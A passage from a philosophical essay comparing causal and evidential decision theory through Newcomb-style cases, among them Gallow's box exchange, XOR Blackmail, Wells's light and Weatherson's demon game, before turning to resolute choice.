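The agent accepts the bet if it thinks the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. Knowing this, it values pressing at −$0.50 and not pressing at 0.5 − 2q dollars, where q is now its credence that the predictor expected a press. If it starts with q = 0.7, not pressing is worth −$0.90, so it presses. It then accepts the bet and loses $0.50 whatever the prediction was. It could have not pressed the button and refused the bet, at no cost.

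Pressing resembles the Monday payment. The agent thinks that if it didn't press, it would accept a bet it would probably lose, and that $0.50 is a reasonable price for avoiding the bet.

Schwarz replies that an agent shouldn't keep an initial credence of 0.7 after deliberating. Suppose the predictor is nearly infallible. An agent sure of pressing expects to lose $0.50, and an agent sure of not pressing expects to gain $0.50. Both acts support themselves, and Schwarz favours the form of CDT that requires the better one. An agent who follows it doesn't press the button and wins the bet, as an agent who follows EDT does. In Spencer's variant, the agent following this form of CDT also takes one box and so avoids the loss.

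Other forms of CDT do worse. If CDT permits any self-supporting act, it permits the sure loss, and if starting credences determine the choice, some agents must accept that loss. The view that compares total payoffs ranks pressing and not pressing equally, since each row totals −$1 once the agent expects to bet. In Spencer's variant, the totals are −$50 for one box and −$30 for both, so this view requires the sure loss whatever the agent's starting credences. Schwarz's version avoids the sure loss but still faces the earlier objection to comparing payoffs in different states.

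### Paying to exchange a box

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes an exchange in which choosing the best self-supporting act doesn't help, because CDT's advice doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. The agent will end up with one of three boxes. A predictor has filled them based on which box it expects the agent to end up with. A negative amount is money the agent owes.

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
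|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80% of the time, and each of the two possible mistakes has a 10% chance. Suppose the agent picks box A. An assistant then offers to exchange it for box B for $60, and box C is no longer available. If a is the agent's credence that it will keep A, its credences in the three predictions are 0.1 + 0.7a for A, 0.8 − 0.7a for B and 0.1 for C. Therefore

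U(keep A) = −100(0.8 − 0.7a) + 100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70

U(switch to B) = 100(0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 × 0.1 − 60 = 70a − 60

Switching is worth $10 more for every value of a. By the same reasoning, an agent that picked B would pay to exchange it for C, and one that picked C would pay to exchange it for A. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help, because the agent will pay to switch no matter which box it picks first.

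The final box is worth $0 on average, so the agent loses $60 on average. If it had picked that box at the start and kept it, it would have been $60 better off wherever the money was. The agent still has a 10% chance of finding $100 and coming out $40 ahead. With an infallible predictor, it loses $60 every time.

The assistant could charge anything up to $70. For a predictor of accuracy r whose mistakes are evenly split, the limit is 50(3r − 1) dollars. The limit is positive whenever r is above 1/3, so the predictor only needs to do better than guessing.

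Gallow's argument relies on a principle he calls Minimal CDT. Under this principle, if one of two available acts has the higher causal value whichever the agent chooses, the agent must choose that act. All the forms of CDT compared above satisfy this principle.

A CDT agent will also pay $60 to change the order in which it receives the offers. In the first order, it may take A, or refuse A and then choose between B and C. It knows that it would choose C over B, so it compares A with C and takes A. In the second order, it may take B, or refuse B and then choose between A and C. It knows that it would choose A over C, so it compares B with A and takes B. Since B is worth $70 more to it than A, it pays $60 to get the second order. It could have had B without paying by refusing A in the first order and then choosing B.

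Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, compares the exchange to Newcomb's problem. The similarity is clearest with an infallible predictor. Once C is unavailable, the agent can rule out the third column, and switching from A to B is $40 better in both remaining columns. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because doing so dominates should also pay to switch.

In Newcomb's problem, defenders of CDT can say that the predictor gave one-boxers more money. Gallow denies that this excuse works here, because an agent that was indifferent between any two boxes would refuse to pay and end up richer in the same environment. Schwarz answers that the setup still favours EDT agents. The predictor puts $0 in the first box an EDT agent picks, because it expects the agent to keep that box, but puts a bill for $100 in the first box a CDT agent picks, because it expects the agent to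 switch. This explains why the CDT agent wants to get rid of its first box, but not why it should pay $60 for a box it could have picked at the start.

The loss also requires a predictor that can foresee an arbitrary first pick. Schwarz, replying to Gallow in the comments on *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, points out that the agent has no reason to prefer any of the three boxes. If it picks one at random and the predictor can't foresee the result, all three predictions remain equally likely. Keeping the box is then worth $0 and switching is worth −$60, so a CDT agent keeps it.

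### Spencer's Guaranteed Principle

Spencer criticises a preference that CDT agents have at a single time. A decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows that some particular option would pay it, and forces an amount if the agent knows that every option would pay it. According to his Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount.

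The reasoning is that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. She would rather face a decision where $40 is the only option than one where $35 is. Adding options alongside the $40 shouldn't make that decision less attractive, because she can ignore them. Spencer restricts the principle to perfectly rational agents, because someone with a brain lesion that makes her pick terrible options would be wise to accept the $35 rather than face the decision with more options.

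In Spencer's case, a CDT agent chooses between two rooms. In the first she must take $35, and in the second she can take a box or an envelope that guarantees her $40. She still prefers the first room. If the predictor is almost perfect, entering the second room is worth about $0 to her, because she expects to take an empty box. In Spencer's less extreme example, she is 80% confident that one box holds $100 and 20% confident that each box holds $50. If one box holds the $100, she has a 20% chance of taking it. The second room is then worth 0.8 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26 to her, which is still less than $35.

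Spencer thinks the agent's mistake is her disposition to take a box, not her choice of the first room given what she would do in the second, since a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own choices. If the agent could choose a whole plan at once, CDT would tell her to enter the second room and take a box, and the conflict with the principle would disappear. But Spencer denies that such plans are options, since the agent can choose only a room now and must choose what to take later.

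### Treating a later choice as someone else's

Limited control can also be used to defend CDT. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that an agent should make the most of its present situation and treat its later acts as those of another agent. If two prisoners both confess, each would have done better had both stayed silent, but neither could have brought that about. Similarly, an agent that takes one box and bets "right" in Newcomb Insurance would have gained $50 by doing the opposite at both steps, but it controls only one choice at a time.

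Brian Hedden defends a more general view in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He argues that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time don't directly depend on her attitudes at other times, and that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. In one argument, he imagines a machine that destroys a traveller and creates two exact copies of her in different cities. To know what each copy ought to believe, we need to know what evidence it has, but not whether it is the original traveller. Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, quotes him as still holding that rationality belongs to the "time slice", meaning the person at a moment.

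*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) applies a similar idea to action. On this view, a person's options are the decisions she can make now, so a sequence of acts isn't something she ought or ought not to choose. In one example, a left-wing nobleman of 20 expects to become right-wing. He signs a contract to give $50,000 to left-wing causes when he is 60, and at 60 he gives another $50,000 to right-wing causes. The donations cancel out, and at both ages he would have preferred to give nothing to either side. Few philosophers would infer from this that changing one's political views is irrational.

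But the nobleman's aims change and the prisoners want different things, whereas an agent in Newcomb Insurance wants the most money throughout and learns nothing about the boxes except through its own choice. Schwarz admits that this is puzzling. If the agent made both choices at once, CDT would rule out betting "right" with either choice of boxes, because both plans would be dominated. It seems strange that a short delay should reverse this advice.

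Schwarz answers that making both choices at once gives the agent more control, but also changes what the predictor is likely to have expected. An agent that controls both choices can't settle on a plan, because whenever it leans towards taking one number of boxes, the other looks better. If the predictor can't foresee how this indecision will end, the agent gets $75 on average. An agent that makes the choices separately can settle on one box, bet "right" and expect about $125 from a nearly infallible predictor, so being able to bind itself would make it poorer.

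This explains why the two situations differ, but not how two selves with the same aim can work against each other. Spencer's explanation is based on their beliefs. In his variant with the $10 and the debt, suppose the earlier self thinks the two predictions are equally likely, while the later self has updated on the choice of boxes and is 90% confident that the predictor is right.

| | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self |
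|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | −$25 | $55 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $35 | −$45 |

The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, and the later self does better by betting "right", whatever the other does. Together these choices lose $15, although both selves would prefer the $25 from taking one box and betting "wrong". This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Spencer thinks both choices are rational.

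Gallow similarly describes the losses in his exchange as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Schwarz objects that no such tragedy can arise among people who care only about the same total. Spencer's table is a counterexample if the agent's selves disagree about the facts.

But after enough deliberation, the earlier and later selves may hardly disagree. An agent that has settled on taking both boxes is 90% confident that the predictor expected this, and taking them doesn't change that confidence. Both selves then value taking both boxes and betting "right" at −$15. They differ only about what would happen if the agent took one box. The earlier self thinks the opaque box would still hold the debt, so betting "right" would lose badly. The later self, having taken one box, would infer that the box held $50 and would bet "right".

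Schwarz uses this difference to question whether Psycho Insurance produces a sure loss. Suppose the agent is confident that it will press the button. If it would still believe, after not pressing, that the predictor had expected a press, it would refuse the bet and end up with $0. That is better than losing $0.50, so expecting to press wouldn't make pressing the better choice.

An agent that updates on what it has done can't give this reply. If it left the button alone, it would conclude that the predictor had expected this, and it would accept the bet. It presses the button because it foresees that its later self will use evidence that CDT ignores now. Calling the later self another agent describes this conflict but gives no independent reason to accept it.

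Hedden would say that no such reason is needed. On his view, arguments from losses over time beg the question, because they assume that a person's attitudes at different times must fit together. So the lack of any relevant change between the two choices doesn't refute him. But his view doesn't answer criticisms of what an agent prefers at one time. In Spencer's case, before the agent has entered either room, she prefers $35 to a room with a guaranteed $40. In Gallow's exchange, no first pick would prevent the payment, so the harm comes entirely from the later decision to switch.

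### Could anyone set up Newcomb Insurance?

In *When to take one box, when to take two*, published in August 2026, the statistician Radford Neal argues that nobody could set up Newcomb Insurance without fantastic technology, although he thinks an ordinary Newcomb problem is feasible. A predictor might be right often enough on average by sorting people into categories. But the agent must also remain at least 75% confident in the prediction after considering everything it knows about its own deliberation. Neal thinks that a careful CDT agent might be unable to do so:

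1. The agent chooses a plan for both steps and expects its later self to follow it. It rejects the dominated plans, so it will bet "wrong" and has only to decide how many boxes to take.
2. Whichever it leans towards, the other looks better. It keeps changing its mind until time runs out, which makes its final choice effectively random.
3. The agent stops favouring either plan only when they are worth the same. If p is its credence that the predictor expected one box, this means 75 = 200p − 25, so p = 1/2.
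4. If the final choice is independent of the prediction and p is 1/2, the predictor has only a 50% chance of being right. The agent then has no reason to bet "right".

Putting money in the transparent box doesn't repair the decision problem. With b dollars there, p becomes 1/2 − b/200, and the predictor's accuracy can't exceed 1/2 + b/200. Reaching 75% would take at least $50, but with more than $50, taking both boxes and betting "right" is no longer dominated.

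Neal's argument depends mainly on its first step. But he finds that sophisticated choice leads to an apparently stable decision, because an agent that foresees betting "right" grows more confident in whichever choice of boxes it leans towards. A predictor might be able to classify such agents accurately. Neal doubts that first impressions should settle the matter, but doesn't pursue the point. His argument therefore works for agents that choose whole plans or choose myopically, but not clearly for the sophisticated agents that Ahmed's case is aimed at. It also doesn't apply to the later choice in Gallow's exchange, where switching looks better whatever the agent expects.

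Neal then supposes that the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail. He assumes that the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it isn't the real agent, so the agent gives a credence of 1/2 to being the simulation. The simulation's choice of boxes determines the prediction, and the real agent's choices determine the rest of the payoff. Suppose the other copy takes one box and bets "right":

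| This copy's plan | Payoff if it is real | Payoff if it is the simulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | $125 | $125 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $125 | $100 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | −$75 | −$25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$75 | $50 |

Taking one box and betting "right" is best for an agent that expects its copy to do the same, so this plan is ratifiable. Neal finds that no other plan is ratifiable or could be worth more than $125. CDT therefore recommends the same plan as EDT, and the agent still wants to bet "right" when it reaches the bet.

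This result requires that neither copy can tell whether it is the real one or the simulation, and that the simulated copy cares about the real one's winnings. These assumptions also change the problem, because the agent's choice may now cause the prediction, which CDT takes into account. The same assumptions would protect the agent in Gallow's exchange. Suppose both copies hold box A and the simulation is perfect. If the other copy keeps the box, keeping is worth $0 and switching −$30 on average. If the other copy switches, keeping is worth −$30 and switching −$60. Keeping is $30 better in both cases, so the agent keeps its box and loses no money.

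Neal questions whether it is reasonable to assume such accurate simulation when an agent might keep changing its mind, because even a tiny error in the simulation could grow until it produced a different choice.

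## How evidential decision theory can be made to pay

An EDT agent turns down the boxes in Adversarial Offer and keeps its first pick in Gallow's exchange because it treats an act as evidence both while choosing it and afterwards. But what an act is evidence of depends on what the agent already knows. An observation can remove the evidence an act would have provided, or make the act evidence about something it previously had no bearing on. Either way, the observation may reverse EDT's ranking of two acts. An agent that uses sophisticated choice foresees this and may pay to avoid the observation or to bind its later self.

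### When looking removes the evidence

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if it expected the agent to take only that box on finding it full, and otherwise left it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work through the case with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. An agent that sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. Because it already knows what the boxes contain, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. If the second box is empty, both theories still recommend taking both boxes, for $1,000 instead of nothing.

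The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the box empty. Followers of either theory get 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 on average. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind if they saw the million, but take both boxes otherwise, gets $990,010 on average. An EDT agent that hasn't yet looked would therefore pay up to $979,010 to bind itself to that behaviour. A CDT agent would pay as much if the predictor had not yet made its forecast.

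Schwarz thinks that taking both boxes is rational in the transparent Newcomb problem because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million. Yudkowsky and Soares would judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, which is one of the ideas behind updateless theories. The case is awkward for EDT because an agent who follows it can defend one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem by pointing to her winnings, but in the transparent version she takes both boxes and usually ends up as poor as the two-boxers she criticised.

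Wells uses this change of mind to make the agent pay. In his variant, the agent can look inside the opaque box for free but must pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor forecast only which boxes the agent would take and is right 90% of the time. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, which EDT values at $101,000. If it doesn't look, it will take only the opaque box, which EDT values at $900,000 before the fee. So it will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. For a predictor of accuracy a, the highest fee it will pay is $2,000,000 × a − $1,001,000.

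A CDT agent looks, takes both boxes and averages $101,000, which is no more than an EDT agent keeps after paying the highest fee. Wells therefore doesn't use this case to argue that EDT agents do worse than CDT agents. Someone who looked and then took one box anyway would do better than either, but Wells attributes her success, like that of the blue-eyed people who got rich by leaving $1,000 behind, to the luck of being the kind of person the predictor favours.

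### Good's theorem

Paying to stay ignorant conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Under this theorem, someone who maximises expected value should never expect to do worse by receiving free evidence before deciding. Suppose the face-down card from the earlier betting game is equally likely to be red or black. Without looking, the agent does best by betting on either colour, for an average of $2.50. If it looks first, it always bets on the right colour and gets $4.

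In general, let e stand for something the agent might observe. Then

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ Σ P(K | e) × payoff(A, K) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(K) × payoff(A, K)

Here maxₐ means the value of the best act, and the unlabelled sums run over the states K. The left side is the value of choosing after the observation, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The proof is short:

1. The agent could ignore the observation and perform whichever act looked best beforehand.
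2. The credences P(K | e), averaged over the possible observations, give back P(K). Ignoring the observation is therefore worth exactly as much as choosing now.
3. Choosing the best act after each observation is worth at least as much as ignoring it.

The second step uses the same P(e) and P(K) whatever the agent is going to do. An EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem can't do that, because its chance of finding the box full is 0.9 if it will take one box and 0.1 if it will take both. Switching to both boxes after looking gains $1,000 each time, but an agent that will switch is much less likely to find the million.

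The theorem holds for CDT as long as neither looking nor the later choice is evidence about the states. When looking is evidence about them, the theorem can fail for CDT too. Patrick Maher described a case like this in 1990. A Professor Finkelstein has placed a quarter in a black box, and the agent may bet that the coin lies heads up, winning 50 cents if it does and losing $1 if it doesn't. Before deciding, the agent may look inside a white box.

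Suppose that what the agent would see there gives it no information about the black box. Finkelstein has predicted whether the agent will look, with 90% accuracy, and has placed the quarter heads up if he expected it to look and tails up if he didn't. An agent that looks becomes 90% confident of heads and bets, because the bet is then worth 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.35. An agent that doesn't look becomes 90% confident of tails and doesn't bet.

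According to EDT, looking is worth $0.35, so EDT recommends it. CDT calculates the value of looking from the agent's present credence q in heads, which gives 0.5q − (1 − q) = 1.5q − 1 dollars. A CDT agent that is undecided about whether to look has q = 0.5, so it expects to lose $0.25 if it looks and then bets. If Finkelstein charges $0.20 for the right not to look, the agent pays. It is then $0.20 poorer wherever the quarter lies, though it could have looked for free and refused the bet.

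This result depends on what the CDT agent expects to do. If the agent is more than about 71% sure that it will look, q is above 2/3 and CDT recommends looking. Both acts are self-supporting, so the form of CDT that requires the better of two self-supporting acts also recommends looking. The EDT agent's payment in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend in this way on how likely it thinks it is to choose each act.

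### XOR Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem in which an observation creates the misleading evidence. Levinstein and Soares (2020) use it as their main objection to EDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether the homeowner would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner would pay (an "exclusive or", or XOR). The letter explains this rule.

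If the letter arrives, the rule implies that the homeowner has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. EDT therefore assigns −$1,000 to paying and −$1,000,000 to refusing, so she pays. An infallible sender could have demanded almost the whole $1,000,000. Under CDT, she should refuse, because she either has termites already or doesn't, and paying costs $1,000 in both cases.

The table shows what the two kinds of homeowner lose.

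| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| House has termites | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| House has no termites | letter, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

If 10% of houses have termites, then on average people who would pay lose $100,900 and people who would refuse lose $100,000. Being willing to pay only changes the conditions under which the letter arrives, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains, and doesn't protect anyone's house.

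Before any letter comes, EDT agrees with this. The homeowner's disposition to pay is no evidence about termites at that point, because termites are equally common among payers and refusers. She would spend up to $900 to bind herself to refusing, or to have someone burn her mail unread. Once the letter arrives, paying becomes evidence about termites, because the letter rules out two of the four combinations in the table, a payer with termites and a refuser without them.

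Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she knows exactly what she believes and wants, so the tickle defence fails. They add that she still prefers to pay if she is already sure that she will. The only exception they find is when she is certain she will refuse, because the value EDT gives to paying is then undefined. This is the division by zero from the five-and-ten problem, and it would be odd to rely on it as a safeguard.

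The sender doesn't need to be infallible either. Suppose she predicts what a homeowner would do with 90% accuracy and applies her rule to that forecast. After a letter, the chance of termites is about 1% given payment and 50% given refusal. Under EDT, the expected value of paying is about −$13,200 and that of refusing is −$500,000. Because the damage is a thousand times the payment, an accuracy of 50.2% would be enough to make an EDT homeowner pay.

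The sender collects money only from people who would pay. People who would refuse get a letter only when they have termites, so for them it is a free warning. If 5% of homeowners would pay, the sender makes an average of $45 for each house she investigates, before paying for the inspection and postage.

The letter writer can't save money by openly writing only to people she expects to pay. If recipients knew she did this, and wrote only when their houses had no termites, a letter would mean there were no termites whatever they did next. An agent following EDT would then throw it away. The letters to people who refuse bring in no money, but they make refusing evidence of termites.

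Among all homeowners, people who would refuse to pay do better than people who would pay. A defender of EDT could still justify paying by its results among people who receive the letter, since everyone in that group who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites. But the sender chose the recipients so that this would be true. Anyone who defends paying by average winnings therefore has to specify which group to average over.

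### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius and his critics disagree over the same question about averages. In his example, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and an agent must bet on one of the teams before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win or lose.

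If an EDT agent hears that it will win its bet, it values a bet on the Red Sox at $2 and a bet on the Yankees at $1. If it hears that it will lose, the values are −$1 and −$2. Either way, it bets on the Red Sox, who win only 10% of the time, so it loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius argued that a CDT agent would rely on the 90% chance that the Yankees win, always bet on them, and gain an average of 70 cents a game.

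In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) reply that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of acts. Wells makes the relevant comparison, which is between agents who hear the same announcement. Among those told they will win, Red Sox bettors make $2 and Yankees bettors make $1. Among those told they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2. The 70-cent loss appears only when the average covers both announcements, and EDT doesn't recommend the Red Sox before the announcement.

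This reply shows that EDT's advice at each moment is best by EDT's standard at that moment, but the advice at different moments still conflicts. An agent that could silence the predictor would bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents a game instead of losing 70 cents, so under EDT silencing the predictor is worth up to $1.40 a game.

Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. One difficulty is that no predictor could be perfect for an agent that bets on the Yankees if told it will lose and on the Red Sox if told it will win. When the Yankees are going to win, either prediction leads the agent to make a bet that falsifies it. The example therefore implicitly limits how its agents may respond to predictions.

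Arntzenius's claim about CDT also assumes that the agent has no beliefs about how it will bet. Wells shows that without this assumption, an agent told that it will lose its bet faces the same instability as in Death in Damascus. CDT recommends betting on the Yankees only if the agent is more than 2/3 confident that they will win. But since the agent knows its bet will lose, its credence that the Yankees will win must equal its credence that it will bet on the Red Sox. Whichever team it expects to bet on, the other therefore looks better.

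A CDT agent that knows how it chooses therefore can't count on always betting on the Yankees. Wells concludes that this agent, too, would pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. So the case gives CDT no clear advantage over EDT, and it shows a second way CDT can recommend paying to avoid free information.

### Wells's light

Wells wanted a case in which only EDT changes its mind. He returns to the box that holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The agent can take the box for nothing or buy it for $3,000. After someone filled the box, a predictor forecast whether the agent would buy it, and then set a light:

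- If the box holds the check and the predictor expected the agent to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected the agent to buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, another coin toss decides.

The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. The figures below are the values EDT assigns when the agent looks and believes the predictor is infallible.

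| | Chance of the check if it buys | Value of buying | Chance of the check if it doesn't | Value of taking the box for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 1 | $3,000 | 2/3 | $2,667 |
| Light off | 1/3 | −$3,667 | 0 | −$4,000 |

Whatever the light shows, buying seems better by $333. Before the agent looks at the light, however, the chance of the check is 1/2 for both acts, so buying is worth −$2,000 and taking the box for free is worth $1,000.

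These values are consistent because buying is also evidence about the light. The light is on with probability 1/4 if the agent buys and 3/4 if it doesn't, and a light that is off is bad news. Before the agent looks, EDT counts this against buying. Once the agent has seen the light, buying no longer gives it evidence about the light, and buying is better news than not buying. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison holds in every subgroup but reverses in the whole population. The bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox have the same structure.

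An EDT agent foresees that it would buy the box after looking, so it assigns looking a value of −$2,000. If it pays the $2,000 fee, it expects to take the box for free and gain $1,000, for a net value of −$1,000. That is the smaller loss, so it pays. A CDT agent sees that taking the box for free is $3,000 better than buying it, whatever the box holds, so it has no reason to pay the fee. It looks at the light, takes the box for free and averages $1,000.

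With these amounts, an EDT agent that has seen the light buys the box only if the predictor is right more than about 96.8% of the time. If the price is lower, the predictor can be less accurate. With a predictor that is right 75% of the time, the agent would still buy the box at any price up to $1,333. The agent would pay anything up to that price not to see the light.

The EDT agent would not have to pay if it could bind itself at the start to looking and then taking the box for free. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have suggested that a theory isn't to blame for bad results that arise only when agents can't bind themselves. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind itself either, and still does better, so the inability to bind can't explain the difference between them. He accepts a weaker claim, that a theory isn't to blame for bad results that no theory can avoid without binding.

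He adds that an EDT agent in this problem would choose to follow CDT throughout if it could guarantee doing so, even though it expects no memory loss, change in values or lapse in rationality. CDT has a similar weakness, since the buyer in Adversarial Offer would pay on Monday to stop himself from following CDT on Tuesday.

### Ahmed's reply and Weatherson's game

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a problem in which EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents despite having the same opportunities. He derives four possible decision problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each, though typically with better opportunities. He also offers a case in which CDT agents do worse than EDT agents despite having equal opportunities.

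According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the two agents have different evidence about what is going to happen when they decide about the fee, because each knows that it will use its own theory at the second step. Comparing their winnings therefore isn't a fair test of how they chose at the first step. A CDT agent would also pay the fee if it expected to become an EDT agent before the second step.

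Weatherson doubts that defenders of EDT can give this reply without weakening their own case. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the CDT agent believes that the opaque box is empty and the EDT agent believes that it is full. If such differences in belief make a comparison unfair, then one-boxers' winnings don't support EDT either.

The reply also matters less for whether EDT can be exploited than for which theory is better. We can see that the EDT agent gives money away without comparing it with any other agent, because it would have been $2,000 better off looking at the light and then taking the box for free, whatever the box held.

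Weatherson's own case is a game against a demon. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it only to the chooser, who then announces Up or Down. The demon hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. It gains by guessing correctly, and it has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the chooser would do after heads and after tails. The chooser's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
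|---|---|---|
| Heads, chooser says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, chooser says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, chooser says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, chooser says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says Up, because the worst result of Up is better than the best result of Down. If the demon expects the chooser to say Up after tails as well, it learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random. It also guesses at random if the announcement surprises it.

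After tails, these rules produce the earlier table that separated the forms of CDT. Up gives 34 if the demon predicted Up and 40 if it predicted Down, while Down gives 22 and 44 respectively. EDT compares the payoffs when the demon has predicted correctly, which are 34 for Up and 44 for Down, and recommends Down. The demon can then infer from the announcement how the coin landed. The chooser gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

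Followers of Gallow's form of CDT compare the totals, 74 for Up and 66 for Down, so they always say Up. The demon has to guess, and the followers average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

After tails, an EDT agent gains 10 by being the kind of chooser who says Down. But if the coin lands heads, the demon now guesses heads every time, so she loses her chance of 400. Once she has seen tails, EDT gives her no reason to care about that loss. Before the toss, though, she would pay up to 85 to bind herself to saying Up.

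Weatherson argues that Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply here. The chooser makes only one choice after seeing the coin. Followers of both theories who see tails believe that they would have said Up after heads, and that the demon predicted this. So Weatherson thinks different beliefs can't explain why they choose differently.

This is a simplification, because a chooser who knows her own theory also has a view about what the demon expected her to do after tails, and an EDT agent's view will differ from that of someone who follows Gallow's theory. But both can agree that Down will probably bring 44 and Up about 34. Their theories differ over whether that comparison should settle the choice.

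Weatherson takes the case to show that average winnings are a poor way to decide between theories on which only what can still happen matters, not that Gallow's theory is better. If x replaces the 400, followers of Gallow's theory average (108 + x) / 4, while EDT agents still average 42. EDT agents therefore average more for any x between 0 and 60, although x doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails. The case also doesn't separate EDT from every causal theory, because the form of CDT that requires the best self-supporting act also recommends Down after tails, and its followers average 42.

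### What EDT loses, and to whom

These cases differ in whether the EDT agent loses money or only wins less than it might have.

| Case | What EDT costs the agent | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | $979,010 on average, compared with taking one box on seeing the million | lower winnings |
| Paying not to look in the box | the fee, up to $799,000 | lower winnings |
| XOR Blackmail | $900 on average before the letter, $1,000 after it | expected loss, which becomes a sure loss when the letter arrives |
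| Yankees and Red Sox | $0.70 a game, averaged over both announcements | expected loss, with no option to refuse both bets |
| Wells's light | a $2,000 fee, leaving an average result of −$1,000 | expected loss |
| Weatherson's game | 85 on average, compared with always saying Up | lower winnings |

In Wells's case, the agent is certain to pay the fee, which leaves them $2,000 poorer in either state than another available course would have. They may still come out $4,000 ahead overall if they find the $6,000 check. In XOR Blackmail, the payment is a sure loss only if we hold the termites fixed, as CDT does. A defender of EDT could object to that, just as a defender of CDT objects to the averages used against the buyer in Adversarial Offer. The objection is less convincing when the homeowner would have paid to burn the letter unread.

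In every case that involves a loss, the agent can't avoid having something at stake. The homeowner owns the house whether or not she pays, the gambler has to make one of the bets, and Wells's agent has to take the box. The buyer in Adversarial Offer could have left with his money at every step, but he still lost by following CDT.

This difference follows from the way EDT values acts. If refusing an offer is worth $0 in every state, EDT accepts only when people who accept it in the agent's situation gain on average. An agent therefore can't lose money on average by following EDT if its credences match the true frequencies, it foresees its own later choices, it forgets nothing it has learned, and it can leave with $0 at every step. To make such an agent pay, someone has to find something it already stands to lose and arrange for paying to be evidence that it won't lose it.

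## Resolute choice: carrying out the earlier plan

The buyer who pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer and the EDT agent that pays not to see Wells's light are both protecting themselves from their own later choices. Neither would need to pay if it could later carry out the plan it prefers at the start. Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational agent can do this. His resolute chooser adopts a plan for the whole decision tree and carries it out, even where it would choose differently if it evaluated its options afresh.

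This view gives up separability, the principle that what an agent should do at a choice node depends only on the remaining options, their payoffs and the agent's present credences, not on how it got there or what it once intended. Backward induction relies on this principle because it solves the last choice without reference to the earlier ones. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that an agent that gives up separability can no longer solve a tree this way. He proposes versions of resolute choice that avoid dominated plans and payments to escape information but are still practical to compute.

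Jaffray interprets resolve as cooperation between an earlier and a later self, rather than as the earlier self giving orders to the later one. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wanted a plan that the agent could defend both when planning and when choosing. This condition is demanding. At the start, the cautious player with the urn of unknown mix could defend a plan to wait and then bet on blue, but she could hardly defend it once she knows that the ball isn't green. She then values that bet at $0, and the safe option she passed up would have paid her $50 for certain.

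### Gauthier's farmers

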